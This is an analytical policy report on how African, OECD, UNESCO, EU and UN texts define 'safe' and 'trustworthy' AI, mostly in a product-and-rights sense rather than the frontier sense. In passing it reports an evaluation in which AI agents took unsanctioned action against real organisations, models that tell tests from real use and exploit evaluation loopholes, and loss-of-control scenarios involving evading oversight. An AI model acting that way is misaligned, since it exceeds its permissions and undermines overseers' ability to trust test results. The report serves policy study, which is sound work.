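# How "Trustworthy" and "Responsible AI" Vocabulary Absorbs the Meaning of AI Safety in Global South Policy

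## Two meanings of "AI safety"

"AI safety" has two meanings in public policy, and a single document can contain both. In the first, an AI product is safe if it works as intended, protects personal data, does not discriminate and does not cheat or injure its users. In the second, safety work concerns the risk that the most capable AI models could lead to catastrophe, either because someone uses one to kill a great many people or because people lose control of one. Governments in Africa, India and Latin America mostly mean the first when their strategies promise "safe", "trustworthy" and "responsible" AI, while researchers who study the most advanced models mostly mean the second.

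"Global South" is a loose term. In *Moving Beyond the Term “Global South” in AI Ethics and Policy*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) say it traditionally covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and most of Asia, the Middle East and Oceania, more than 70 countries in all. After interviewing 20 scholars and practitioners, they argue against the term because it lumps very different countries together and hints at backwardness. Their objection is fair, but the term is hard to avoid because officials in Brazil, Ghana and India use it themselves when they ask for a say in AI policy.

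### Frontier safety

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing, coding and operating a computer. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier safety is work to prevent catastrophic harm from these models. The main concerns are that people could use them to cause mass casualties or lose control of them.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence whose advisory panel includes nominees from Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, distinguishes models from systems. It defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform a task, and a system as one or more models plus whatever else people need to use them, such as a chat window or a content filter. This matters here because frontier safety starts from the model, while most ordinary regulation starts from the system,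 which is what the public encounters.

Mass-casualty misuse means people using AI to help make a weapon, or carry out an attack, that could kill very large numbers of people. The usual examples are biological and chemical weapons. Many people who might want such weapons have lacked the expertise to make them, and a model that can describe pathogens and give expert-level laboratory instructions could supply part of that expertise. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This is weaker than a finding that the models do help novices, and the same survey leaves open how far material barriers still prevent such misuse. Expert warnings have since become firmer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites an international consensus statement from April 2026, whose signatories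 hold that improving capabilities in tasks such as pathogen design are already lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Specialists define it differently. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares existing definitions and finds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. Some researchers apply the term only to machines more intelligent than humans, while others require only a "sufficiently capable" one. The paper therefore proposes three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does some harm and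 is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. When the phrase appears in a treaty draft, it may refer to one of the lesser degrees.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the severe versions would require three things. The system must have the necessary abilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. It must tend to use them against its operators' intentions, because someone directed it to or because training left it with goals nobody intended. And people must have deployed it somewhere with enough access and authority to do damage. Experts disagree about all of this. Some think extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never acquire the abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. On evidence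 published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not bring about such a scenario, though the relevant abilities were improving.

In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent (a system that pursues a task with little human oversight) took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the institute dates the activity to 25–28 July and reports that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

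This was not loss of control by the stricter definitions. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and it would probably count as a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale. Still, the activity had gone on over several days, even though professional evaluators were running the exercise. Legislators had begun to write loss of control into law before the incident. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers must identify and report.

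### The product-and-rights meaning

The other meaning has no settled name, because the people who use it just say "safety". This report calls it the "product-and-rights meaning", since its four parts come from both product regulation and the law of individual rights.

Reliability means that a system consistently does what its designers intended, under the conditions they designed it for. A health assistant that gives misleading medical advice is unreliable, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that a user who follows the advice may suffer physical harm. The natural regulator is the sector's own, in this case a health authority.

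Data protection gives people a say over who uses information about them and for what purpose. If a benefits assistant reveals one claimant's medical history to another, that is a breach for a data protection authority to handle, even if everything in the answer is accurate.

Non-discrimination means that a system does not treat people worse because of characteristics such as sex, race, religion, caste or disability. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) cites political scientist Virginia Eubanks's example of hiring algorithms that discriminate against women and racial minorities. An equality commission, a human rights commission or a labour inspectorate would usually handle a complaint about such an algorithm.

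Consumer protection gives consumers truthful information, fair terms and a remedy when something goes wrong. If a lender's chatbot leaves a fee out of a loan quote, the borrower who signs loses money because of a misleading statement. Consumer agencies, which some countries combine with the competition authority, deal with such statements whether a salesperson or a machine makes them.

Each of these cases has a victim who can complain, and often an office that handled such complaints before the product used AI. This partly explains why a government with few technical staff would use "safety" to mean harms of this kind. A system based on complaints is poorly suited to frontier harms, because the developer is often in another country and a regulator that waits for the first complaint about a mass-casualty attack will act too late to prevent it.

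The usage is also common well outside the Global South. Chinasa Okolo opened a webinar at the Washington think tank Brookings (2025) by describing AI safety as a field that works to make systems operate reliably, ethically and beneficially. She complained that discussions of it put Western perspectives and technical risk first and neglect broader harms to society. Chen argues in *The Siren Song of AI Safety* that the people making AI safer are those who strengthen privacy protections and reduce bias. Wang finds both meanings in American policy. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights placed discrimination and bias under its principle of "Safe and Effective Systems". But California's Senate Bill 1047, which never became law, mainly addressed mass casualties and very large financial damage, so a model could satisfy either text and fail the other.

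The two meanings also overlap. Reliability belongs to both, and Bengio and colleagues place it next to loss of control in a chapter on malfunctions. Their general definition of safety, that a system is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction, would also suit a consumer agency. They narrow the meaning through their choice of scope. The 2025 edition of their survey covered bias and privacy, but the 2026 edition dropped both to concentrate on risks at the frontier and left the wider concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel.

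A text can therefore exclude one meaning of "safety" without anyone deciding to reject it. Absorption occurs when a text uses the word only in the product-and-rights sense, leaving the frontier meaning without a separate name. The term describes the text and does not imply that the drafters took the word from its rightful owners. Which meaning came first is disputed.

### Security, trustworthiness and responsibility

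The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines security as resilience to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of a model's source code. Roughly, safety concerns the harm a system does to people, while security concerns what people do to the system. The theft of a frontier model is a security failure, and it becomes a safety matter too if the thief uses the copy to design a weapon. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) draws much the same distinction, though it defines safety unusually broadly, including catastrophic misuse, bias and disruption of the labour market. Official names do not always reflect the distinction. For example, the AI Security Institute tests frontier models to make sure they are safe for public use, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

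Calling AI "trustworthy" is a claim that the system has certain qualities, and international lists of principles usually include safety as one of several. Calling it "responsible" is a claim that people and organisations build and use it in line with ethical principles and law. Either claim can be true without the other. A ministry may consult the public, publish an impact assessment and appoint an official to hear appeals, and still end up with software that gives wrong answers. It may also buy excellent software and use it to harass journalists.

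Neither "trustworthy" nor "responsible" rules out frontier concerns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has the phrase "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem" in its subtitle and includes a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. A reader therefore has to check what the word covers in each text.

### A chatbot that passes every test

A hypothetical social security ministry wants a chatbot to answer questions about pensions. It licenses a frontier model from a foreign developer, and a local contractor adds a chat window, a database of pension rules and a filter that blocks unrelated requests. The ministry then commissions four checks.

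In each official language, testers ask the chatbot a thousand questions with known answers, and it meets the required accuracy. A privacy auditor traces where the conversations go, who can read them and when the contractor deletes them. A bias auditor submits the same questions under names associated with different sexes and communities, and finds no difference in answer quality. A lawyer confirms that users know they are talking to a machine, that it makes no misleading promises and that there is a way to complain. The chatbot passes all four checks and the minister calls it safe, which is true in the product-and-rights meaning of the word.

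All of those checks were on the system. Nobody asked whether the underlying model could help a novice make a biological weapon, whether the developer had tested for that, or whether any outsider had confirmed the result. Testing the pension service would not have shown what the model could do, because the filter would have blocked questions about pathogens as off topic. Someone planning to make such a weapon would have no reason to go through the ministry, because the developer may well sell the same model to other customers with different filters. If the developer has also published the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves), nobody can recall them, and safeguards become easier to remove.

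Another missing question is whether the test results reflect how the model behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. The accuracy score is probably sound, because a model is unlikely to recognise a pension quiz as a test and behave better for it. The concern is greater for tests of dangerous abilities, where a misleadingly low score could clear a model for release. The ministry relies on the developer's tests of these abilities but has not seen them.

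Loss of control is another risk, and it depends partly on what a system can access. Bengio and colleagues note that a model with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. For the chatbot as first built, this risk is close to zero, and an official could sensibly decline to spend money on it. That could change if, a year later, the ministry let the chatbot amend records and approve payments, and the contractor swapped in a newer model. Stix and colleagues would then have the ministry ask whether the task needs each new power, what else that power makes possible, and how to keep the system's permissions to the minimum. Repeating the accuracy test would show whether the right pensioners got paid, but not whether anyone could switch the system off without stopping the payments, or what the model might do with its permissions beyond the task.

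The last gap is in notification. When an evaluator abroad finds that a model has acted outside its instructions, as the British institute did in July 2026, does anyone have to tell a ministry that runs a public service on the same model? None of the four reviewers had reason to ask, because their job, which they did properly, was to review only the product.

### Two answers

People who accept everything in that example can still disagree about whether the vocabulary does any damage.

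On one view, absorbing "safety" into "trustworthy" and "responsible AI" makes frontier risk hard to state in policy. Once an official definition gives "safety" another meaning, an adviser who wants to raise loss of control must either introduce a new term or explain why a system certified as safe may not be safe. The problem grows with time because mandates and budgets tend to follow definitions, and an agency with no word for a risk is unlikely to hire anyone to look for it. People already tend to treat frontier safety as the responsibility of the countries that build frontier models, a framing that Wiaterek and Perlo reject in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries (Extended Abstract)*. Leaving frontier safety to those countries could have serious consequences. According to *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, the effects of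 highly capable AI are likely to fall disproportionately on countries with weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict or economies that depend on labour-intensive exports.

On the other view, the same vocabulary gives frontier-safety arguments attachment points, which are phrases or duties already in a policy text on which a frontier-safety measure could be based without new vocabulary. If a law already obliges public bodies to assess the risks of an AI system before they deploy it, a regulator could ask about the underlying model as part of that assessment, without anyone having to win an argument about what "safety" means. Wang lends this view some support by calling AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for communities that define it differently to work together on it. Wiaterek and colleagues similarly argue that investment in safety and security builds the trust on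 which adoption and foreign investment depend, an argument that a development ministry can accept for development reasons.

Much of the disagreement could be settled by checking, in a given country, whether any existing duty is worded broadly enough to cover the model underneath the product, and whether the body that holds the duty has the staff and access to carry it out.

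## The international lists that define "safe" and "trustworthy"

A ministry that needs a definition of trustworthy AI can copy wording from four international texts: the European Union's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (2019); the AI Principles (2019, revised in 2024) of the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries; UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics (2021); and a resolution of the United Nations General Assembly (2024). None of them is legally binding. A government that copies from them gains mostly vocabulary, because copying creates neither a duty to test models nor an office to do the testing.

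The texts reach well beyond the countries that wrote them. Neither India nor any African country belongs to the OECD, but in June 2019 G20 leaders, including those of India, Brazil and South Africa, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the OECD principles by 2024. UNESCO's wording has spread more directly, since UNESCO helped the African Union with its continental strategy.

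### Safety as one requirement out of seven

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, and asked it for ethics guidelines. The group published them in April 2019. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. From this definition it derived seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability.

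Safety therefore shares one requirement with robustness, while privacy and non-discrimination each have their own. The experts used "safety" only for the engineering part of these product and rights concerns and put the rest under "trustworthy".

The requirement has four parts. Resilience to attack means outsiders cannot easily corrupt the system's data or steal the model. A fallback plan means the system switches to simpler rules or hands over to a person when something goes wrong. For example, the pension chatbot might pass a question it cannot answer to a clerk. Accuracy means the system gives right answers. The fourth part, reliability and reproducibility, means it works across a range of inputs and behaves the same way under the same conditions. The ministry's testers could check all four on the finished chatbot.

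Two sentences in the Guidelines go further. Under resilience to attack, the experts ask developers to consider dual-use applications and abuse by malicious actors. Under general safety, they say the necessary precautions depend on the size of the risk, which in turn depends on the system's capabilities, and that safety measures should be tested early if the development process itself could be especially dangerous. That is close to the reasoning behind frontier safety, and it was published in 2019. But neither sentence appears in the short summaries. The European Commission's web page on the document, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, summarizes the requirement as security, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.

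Some readers narrowed the safety requirement again. PANELFIT, a set of guidelines on data protection, connects each of the same four parts to the EU's data protection law, on the ground that many practical AI systems have to process personal data at some point. This is reasonable advice for a compliance officer, but it also shows how quickly people who work on privacy can turn a safety requirement into a privacy one.

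### The quarrel over red lines and long-term risk

The experts had considered saying more. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, made their disagreements public as soon as the Guidelines came out. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports his account along with interviews with other members. It contains two separate stories that are easy to confuse.

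Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pushed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document, and it was. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC gave the journalists Klöver and Fanta much the same account. She named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment, as a leading opponent of the term. By the journalists' count, 26 of the 52 members represented industry and four were experts in ethics.

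The law firm Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* gives some outside support for this. It notes that an earlier, leaked draft had contained "Red Lines", a list of applications that "should not happen on EU-territory", and that the draft published for consultation had "critical concerns" instead. So the heading had already changed by December 2018, before the public could comment. It is not clear from the leak who asked for the change.

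Apart from autonomous weapons, though, nothing on Metzinger's list has much to do with frontier safety. Citizen scoring and covert identification are rights issues, so removing the red lines first weakened the parts of the document that deal with products and rights.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published in December 2018, had a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns", which opened with a warning that it had proved "highly controversial" and that the members had not agreed on it. It gave three examples: artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. According to a footnote, such an AGI might lose its alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing would guarantee that its goals survived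 repeated rounds of self-improvement. The drafters thought all this improbable and very distant, but they argued for keeping the subsection because a small probability of very great harm still justifies some research.

Most of this is gone from the final version. Klöver and Fanta write that the section disappeared completely except for a footnote. That slightly overstates the cut, because the published Guidelines keep a short paragraph under the old heading and call for regular assessment of such concerns. The group dropped the explanation of how an AI system might escape its designers' intentions. It replaced this with a footnote in which some members count AGI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness as possible long-term concerns, and "many others" think them unrealistic.

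Klöver and Fanta report that the opponents in this second story were academics rather than industry representatives. The ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi reportedly threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Smuha's account, in effect a reply to Metzinger, is consistent with his on this point. She writes that AGI and artificial moral agents caused more argument than any other subject, and that members debated them until the last hour of their last meeting. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they could not agree that AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. The disagreements often cut across stakeholder groups. The more than 500 commenters in the public consultation were split the same way.

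She also points out that the group adopted the text by consensus, so that no stakeholder group could impose its views, and that every member signed it although any of them could have written a dissenting opinion. This defence is weaker than it looks, because a faction that cannot add wording under consensus can still easily block it, and both of Metzinger's complaints are about wording that was removed. Although he signed, he called the result a compromise he was not proud of and, in the same sentence, the best in the world on the subject.

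Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, endorses Metzinger's complaint that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". He is not an independent source, since he discloses that he and Metzinger had worked together on passages that the group did not use.

The draft only partly supports the reading that this was when Europe took frontier risk out of "trustworthy AI". The subsection did not mention people using AI for mass-casualty attacks, so half of what frontier safety now means was missing before anyone cut anything. It also tied loss of control to machine consciousness, a much more speculative subject, which may have made the whole passage easier to dismiss. And it assumed that "all current AI is still domain-specific", which was a fair description in 2018 but is plainly wrong now. A ministry that copies the seven requirements today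 adopts a compromise that experts reached on that assumption, and the list itself does not mention the argument behind it.

Metzinger disliked the name as well. In an English version of his op-ed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. The group had heard that objection during the consultation and, according to Smuha, replied that the phrase covers the people and processes around a system as well as the machine. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger still thought the basic European idea was exactly right. He said that if nobody could trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, trustworthy technology could be Europe's unique selling point.

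### What the OECD changed in 2024

In the preamble to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), governments express the same commercial hope of "turning AI trustworthiness into a competitive parameter in the global marketplace" and call trust a key factor in whether people adopt AI. The document sets out five principles. Safety is again part of one, "robustness, security and safety", while fairness and privacy come under another, on the rule of law and human rights.

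Under the 2019 wording, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, so that they function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse", or other adverse conditions. The rest of the principle covered traceability (keeping records of data and decisions so that someone can analyse the results) and managing risk at each phase.

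This was broader than it sounds. Someone who asks a capable model for help with a pathogen is misusing it in a way that its developer can foresee, and the resulting risk is surely unreasonable. The duty also applies before the product is finished, because the life cycle starts with planning and includes building and testing models, and anyone who plays an active role in it is an "AI actor". On a plain reading, the OECD had a principle against mass-casualty misuse in 2019. Nothing in the text suggests that it was written with such misuse in mind, and an official looking for examples would find none.

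The OECD's member governments revised the principles in May 2024. They extended the safety principle to "safety and/or security risks" and added two paragraphs to it. Under the first, on control, there should be mechanisms, as appropriate, to override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The second covers protecting the integrity of information while respecting freedom of expression. The governments also moved traceability and risk management to the principle on accountability.

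The paragraph on control comes closer to loss of control than anything else in the four texts. Overriding, repairing and decommissioning match, almost one for one, the directing, correcting and stopping in the definition of loss of control. "Undesired behaviour" is also usefully broad, because a regulator would not have to prove that a system had broken down or had already harmed anyone.

However, "as appropriate" doesn't specify who decides when a mechanism is necessary. The wording also assumes that the mechanism will work, whereas the worry about severe loss of control is that a capable system might evade its overseers. Decommissioning a system requires control of every copy, which nobody has once a developer has published the model's weights.

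The OECD's background note summarises the change as allowing systems to be corrected or shut down "by human interaction", but the principle itself does not mention humans. Perhaps the drafters thought the human role too obvious to state. An automatic cut-off would satisfy the principle, and might be the better mechanism for fast systems, but a person who copies only the principle loses the idea that people should be in charge.

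The revision also changed two neighbouring principles. Under human rights, governments added that safeguards such as human oversight should address "intentional misuse" and uses outside a system's intended purpose. Under accountability, the list of risks to manage now reads "harmful bias, human rights including safety, security, and privacy", followed by labour and intellectual property rights. The revised OECD text therefore treats safety both as its own principle, with a new clause on shutting systems down, and as an example of a human right, alongside privacy. A drafter in another country could copy either treatment and be faithful to the source.

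In the OECD's press release on the revision, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann calls the principles "a global reference point for AI policymaking". But a country that wrote its strategy between 2019 and 2024 would have referred to the version without the paragraph on control.

### UNESCO's unwanted harms

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, gives more attention to poorer countries than the other texts do. The preamble says that low- and middle-income countries have been underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics. The recommendation's "safety and security" principle also has the clearest definition of safety in the four texts, describing safety risks as "unwanted harms" and security risks as "vulnerabilities to attack". Under this principle, everyone involved should avoid, prevent and eliminate both throughout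 an AI system's life cycle, for the sake of people, the environment and ecosystems.

An unwanted harm can be of any kind or size, so loss of control would clearly qualify. Mass-casualty misuse is harder to place, because the categories of unwanted harm and security were made for systems that fail or that someone attacks, not for systems that work as intended for a malicious user. If a user persuades a model to help with a weapon, the model has not malfunctioned, and the user wants the harm even if nobody else does. The misuse could count as a security problem if the user exploited a vulnerability, especially by tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards, but it would fit neither category if the model had no safeguards to get around.

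The principle's second and final sentence explains how to achieve all this. "Safe and secure AI" will come from "sustainable, privacy-protective data access frameworks" that allow better training and validation of models on good data. This remedy is surprisingly narrow for such a wide definition. Better data will make a diagnostic tool more accurate for patients whom earlier datasets left out, which is a real gain in safety, but it will not stop a capable model from explaining how to culture a virus and could improve the explanation. An official who looks to the principle for something to do will find only a data policy. This is about as clear a case of absorption as the four texts contain.

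Other paragraphs of the recommendation come closer to frontier concerns without using the word "safety". If a decision's effects may be irreversible or hard to reverse, or may involve life and death, "final human determination should apply". If any harm to human beings or to society at large is possible, there should be a risk assessment and measures to prevent the harm. UNESCO treats trustworthiness as the outcome of putting all the principles into practice, and considers thorough monitoring throughout an AI system's life cycle essential to it.

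Another paragraph covers ceding control. People may choose to rely on AI systems for the sake of efficacy, but "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans", and an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility. This is a rule about blame, though a quick reader could mistake it for a rule against loss of control. It means that no official may excuse a decision by pointing at the software, which is valuable in a benefits office. But the paragraph covers only control that somebody decides to hand over, not a system that gets out of control without anyone deciding anything. A human would still be responsible in that case, but the rule would be of little use.

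The European experts had disagreed over whether AGI belonged in a document on ethics. UNESCO's member states raise a long-term concern about how people will see themselves. They write that AI could challenge "humans' special sense of experience and agency", with consequences for self-understanding, autonomy, worth and dignity.

### The UN's adjectives

The United States led the drafting of the most recent text, UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. Mishra, in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, reports that more than 120 other member states co-sponsored it and that it was the Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI. Support on that scale is good evidence that governments found the wording acceptable,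 but weaker evidence that they agreed on what it meant.

The resolution's preamble defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems as those "in the non-military domain" that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and responsible. Under this definition, the systems also fully respect human rights and international law, preserve privacy and serve sustainable development. Their life cycle runs from before the design stage to decommissioning.

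"Human-centric" has no agreed test. It could mean that people stay in charge of the system, or just that the system is pleasant to use. "Reliable" comes closer to safety, since a system that pursues goals nobody gave it is not reliable in any ordinary sense. But the word doesn't cover misuse, because a model that gives correct instructions for making a nerve agent every time is still reliable. "Explainable" means that people can find out why a system produced a result. That would help people notice dangerous behaviour early, although an official is more likely to think of a citizen asking why the computer refused her loan.

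"Ethical" is too broad to rule anything in or out. "Inclusive" is about who gets to use AI and in which languages. A lawyer could reasonably read respect for human rights and international law as covering mass-casualty misuse, because human rights include the right to life and international law includes the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Preserving privacy is about data protection, and serving sustainable development is about what people use AI for. "Responsible" normally describes people and organisations, but here it describes a machine, and it is hard to say what it adds.

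The list therefore has no adjective for a system that people can control. Someone would have to argue that "reliable", perhaps together with "human-centric", covers this. The list has no separate explanation of "safe" or "secure", and nothing in it plainly covers resistance to attack. The two words are easier to distinguish in English than in Spanish.

The three older lists treat safety as separate from privacy and non-discrimination. The General Assembly combined "safe", "secure" and "trustworthy" into one phrase with a single definition, which mentions privacy and inclusion but not physical harm. A government that promises "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" can now cite the United Nations for almost all of the product-and-rights meaning.

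The exclusion of military uses has an obvious diplomatic purpose. Mishra reports that the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said when introducing the draft that she hoped the talks would be a model for later ones on peace and security and on the responsible military use of autonomy. The effect on frontier safety is mixed. The resolution still covers a commercial model that a private group uses to plan an attack, because the group is outside the military domain. But it does not cover a ministry of defence that gives an AI system authority over weapons, even though few organisations can give a system more of the access and authority that severe loss of control depends on.

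The resolution's operative part has firmer language than its preamble. Mishra quotes a call on states and others "to refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. A system that nobody can control would be hard to operate in compliance with that law. But the call concerns use, and a developer that has trained a dangerous model but not yet released it is arguably not using it. For that stage, the resolution has a milder provision, which encourages governments to support the testing and mitigation of risks before deployment but does not specify which risks or who should test for them.

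### The four texts compared

The table shows what "safety" covers in each text. The last column gives the wording that someone worried about frontier AI could most easily build on, wherever it appears in the text.

| Text | What "safety" covers | What is absent | Nearest phrase to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's Guidelines (2019) | Resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility | Mass-casualty misuse as a named risk; agreement that loss of control is a real one | Safety measures that depend on the size of the risk and on the system's capabilities |
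| OECD Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Appropriate functioning without unreasonable risk in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions | Any mention of catastrophe; systems that evade a shutdown | Mechanisms to override, repair or decommission systems that show "undesired behaviour" (2024 only) |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | "Unwanted harms", with vulnerability to attack as a separate security risk | A clear place for deliberate misuse; control lost without a human decision | "Final human determination" where effects may be irreversible |
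| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 (2024) | No definition of its own; one list of adjectives for "safe, secure and trustworthy" together | Controllability; resistance to attack; all military uses | "Reliable", and the call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law |

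## The African Union's Continental AI Strategy

The *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) covers the 55 member states of the African Union (AU), more countries than any other AI policy in Africa. The AU's Executive Council adopted it in Accra in July 2024, after UNESCO gave the drafters technical support. The strategy is not binding, but the AU asks its members to write national strategies in line with it and leaves them the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out between 2025 and 2030.

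The AU's stated vision is of "responsible, ethical and African-centric AI". It sorts the main risks into four groups: environmental harm; bias and loss of privacy; what it calls structural risks, including job losses and a widening gap between people with and without access to AI; and risks to African values, such as manipulated elections and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. Neither mass-casualty misuse nor loss of control is on the list. Safety is covered later, in section 2.4.4.2, "Addressing AI Safety and Security", which is about two pages long.

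### A definition about intruders

The section opens by stating that AI systems in Africa must be safe and secure. It defines this as keeping out unauthorised people and "maleficent actors", preventing data breaches, and noticing any security breach in good time, then resolving and isolating it so that nothing further happens.

The definition covers only security in the usual technical sense and gives "safe" no separate meaning. The hypothetical pension chatbot could tell every claimant the wrong retirement age and still meet this definition, as long as nobody broke in and no records leaked. Of the four parts of the product-and-rights meaning, the definition keeps only data protection. The strategy has a long section on discrimination just before this one, and it lists consumer protection laws among those that members should enforce, but it includes neither in its definition of "safe".

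The definition is useful for frontier safety in one respect, since keeping intruders out of an AI system includes preventing theft of the model's weights. But it does not cover a paying customer who asks for help with a pathogen, or anyone who misuses weights the developer has published, because neither is an intruder. The definition also fits badly when a system causes trouble by itself. In the British evaluation of July 2026, AI agents acted against real organisations without permission, although no outsider had got into the agents. An official applying the AU's wording would probably look for the fault in the targeted organisations' defences.

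### From intruders to elections and war

In its next paragraph, the Continental AI Strategy warns that people might use AI to spread disinformation and hate speech, commit gender-based violence, or carry out illegal surveillance. The AU fears that these uses will discredit elections and increase violence on the continent. A police force that uses its own cameras to follow opposition politicians is an authorised user, so its system could meet the definition and still be one of these threats. The strategy does not reconcile the definition with the threats. Because the narrow definition appears first, a ministry looking for one to copy will find it before the broader concerns.

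The section then broadens again to cover large language models, which it says are advancing quickly and creating "new sets of safety and security challenges" that member states should assess on an ongoing basis. The same sentence gives harmful stereotypes as its example, though this would have been a good place to introduce frontier safety. The recommended response comes from cybersecurity. Countries should build the ability to identify, protect against, detect, respond to and recover from threats, and should upgrade their national cybersecurity strategies. Recovery is much less useful as a last step after a mass-casualty attack than after the hacking of a tax office.

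The passage on military AI comes closer to describing a catastrophe than anything else in the section. The drafters worry about autonomous weapons, and also that AI systems could make conflicts worse by wrongly predicting them. Suppose one army's system forecasts an attack that nobody is planning, and the army raises its alert level. The neighbouring army's system registers this as a threat, so the neighbour raises its alert level too. To the first army, this looks like confirmation of the forecast.

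This would not be loss of control under the stricter definitions, because the commanders could still switch the software off, but they would see no reason to. It is still a malfunction that could kill a great many people, and the AU put it under "safety and security" only four months after the UN General Assembly had limited its own definition of safe AI to the non-military domain.

### What the AU took from a British annex

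The middle of the section has a short list of digital, political and physical threats, with a footnote in which the AU cites the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. That paper, which draws partly on intelligence assessments, was written for the frontier AI debate. It is one part of a three-part report published in 2023 around the first AI Safety Summit and introduced by the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The main part, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, is a discussion paper on what the most capable models can do and the risks they bring, including misuse and loss of control. It was meant to support the summit and does not represent government policy. The third part looks further ahead.

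| | UK government annex | African Union strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "safety and security" | Protection, wellbeing and autonomy of civil society and the population | No intruders, no data breaches, quick containment of breaches |
| Digital threats | Cyber-attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images, rated the most likely threats and the ones with the highest impact | The same five, plus gender-based violence through technology and illegal surveillance; no rating |
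| Political threats | Synthetic media that erode democratic engagement and public trust in government; growing more likely | The same, almost word for word; no rating |
| Physical threats | Generative AI inside physical systems, including critical infrastructure | The same, plus military systems |
| Help with weapons | Chemical, biological and radiological weapons | Not on the list |
| Military uses | Excluded | Included |
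| Period | To 2025 | 2025 to 2030 |

The UK government updated the web version of the annex in April 2025, after the AU adopted its strategy, so small differences in wording could come from that update. The larger differences are too consistent for the update to explain.

The AU's drafters adapted the list for African readers. They added surveillance, gender-based violence and military systems, the last of which the British had ruled out of scope. They also dropped the ratings, so a minister cannot tell from the strategy which threats the original assessors thought most pressing. They left out the British definition too, which is about people rather than systems. "Wellbeing" would cover both a wrong retirement age and a biological attack.

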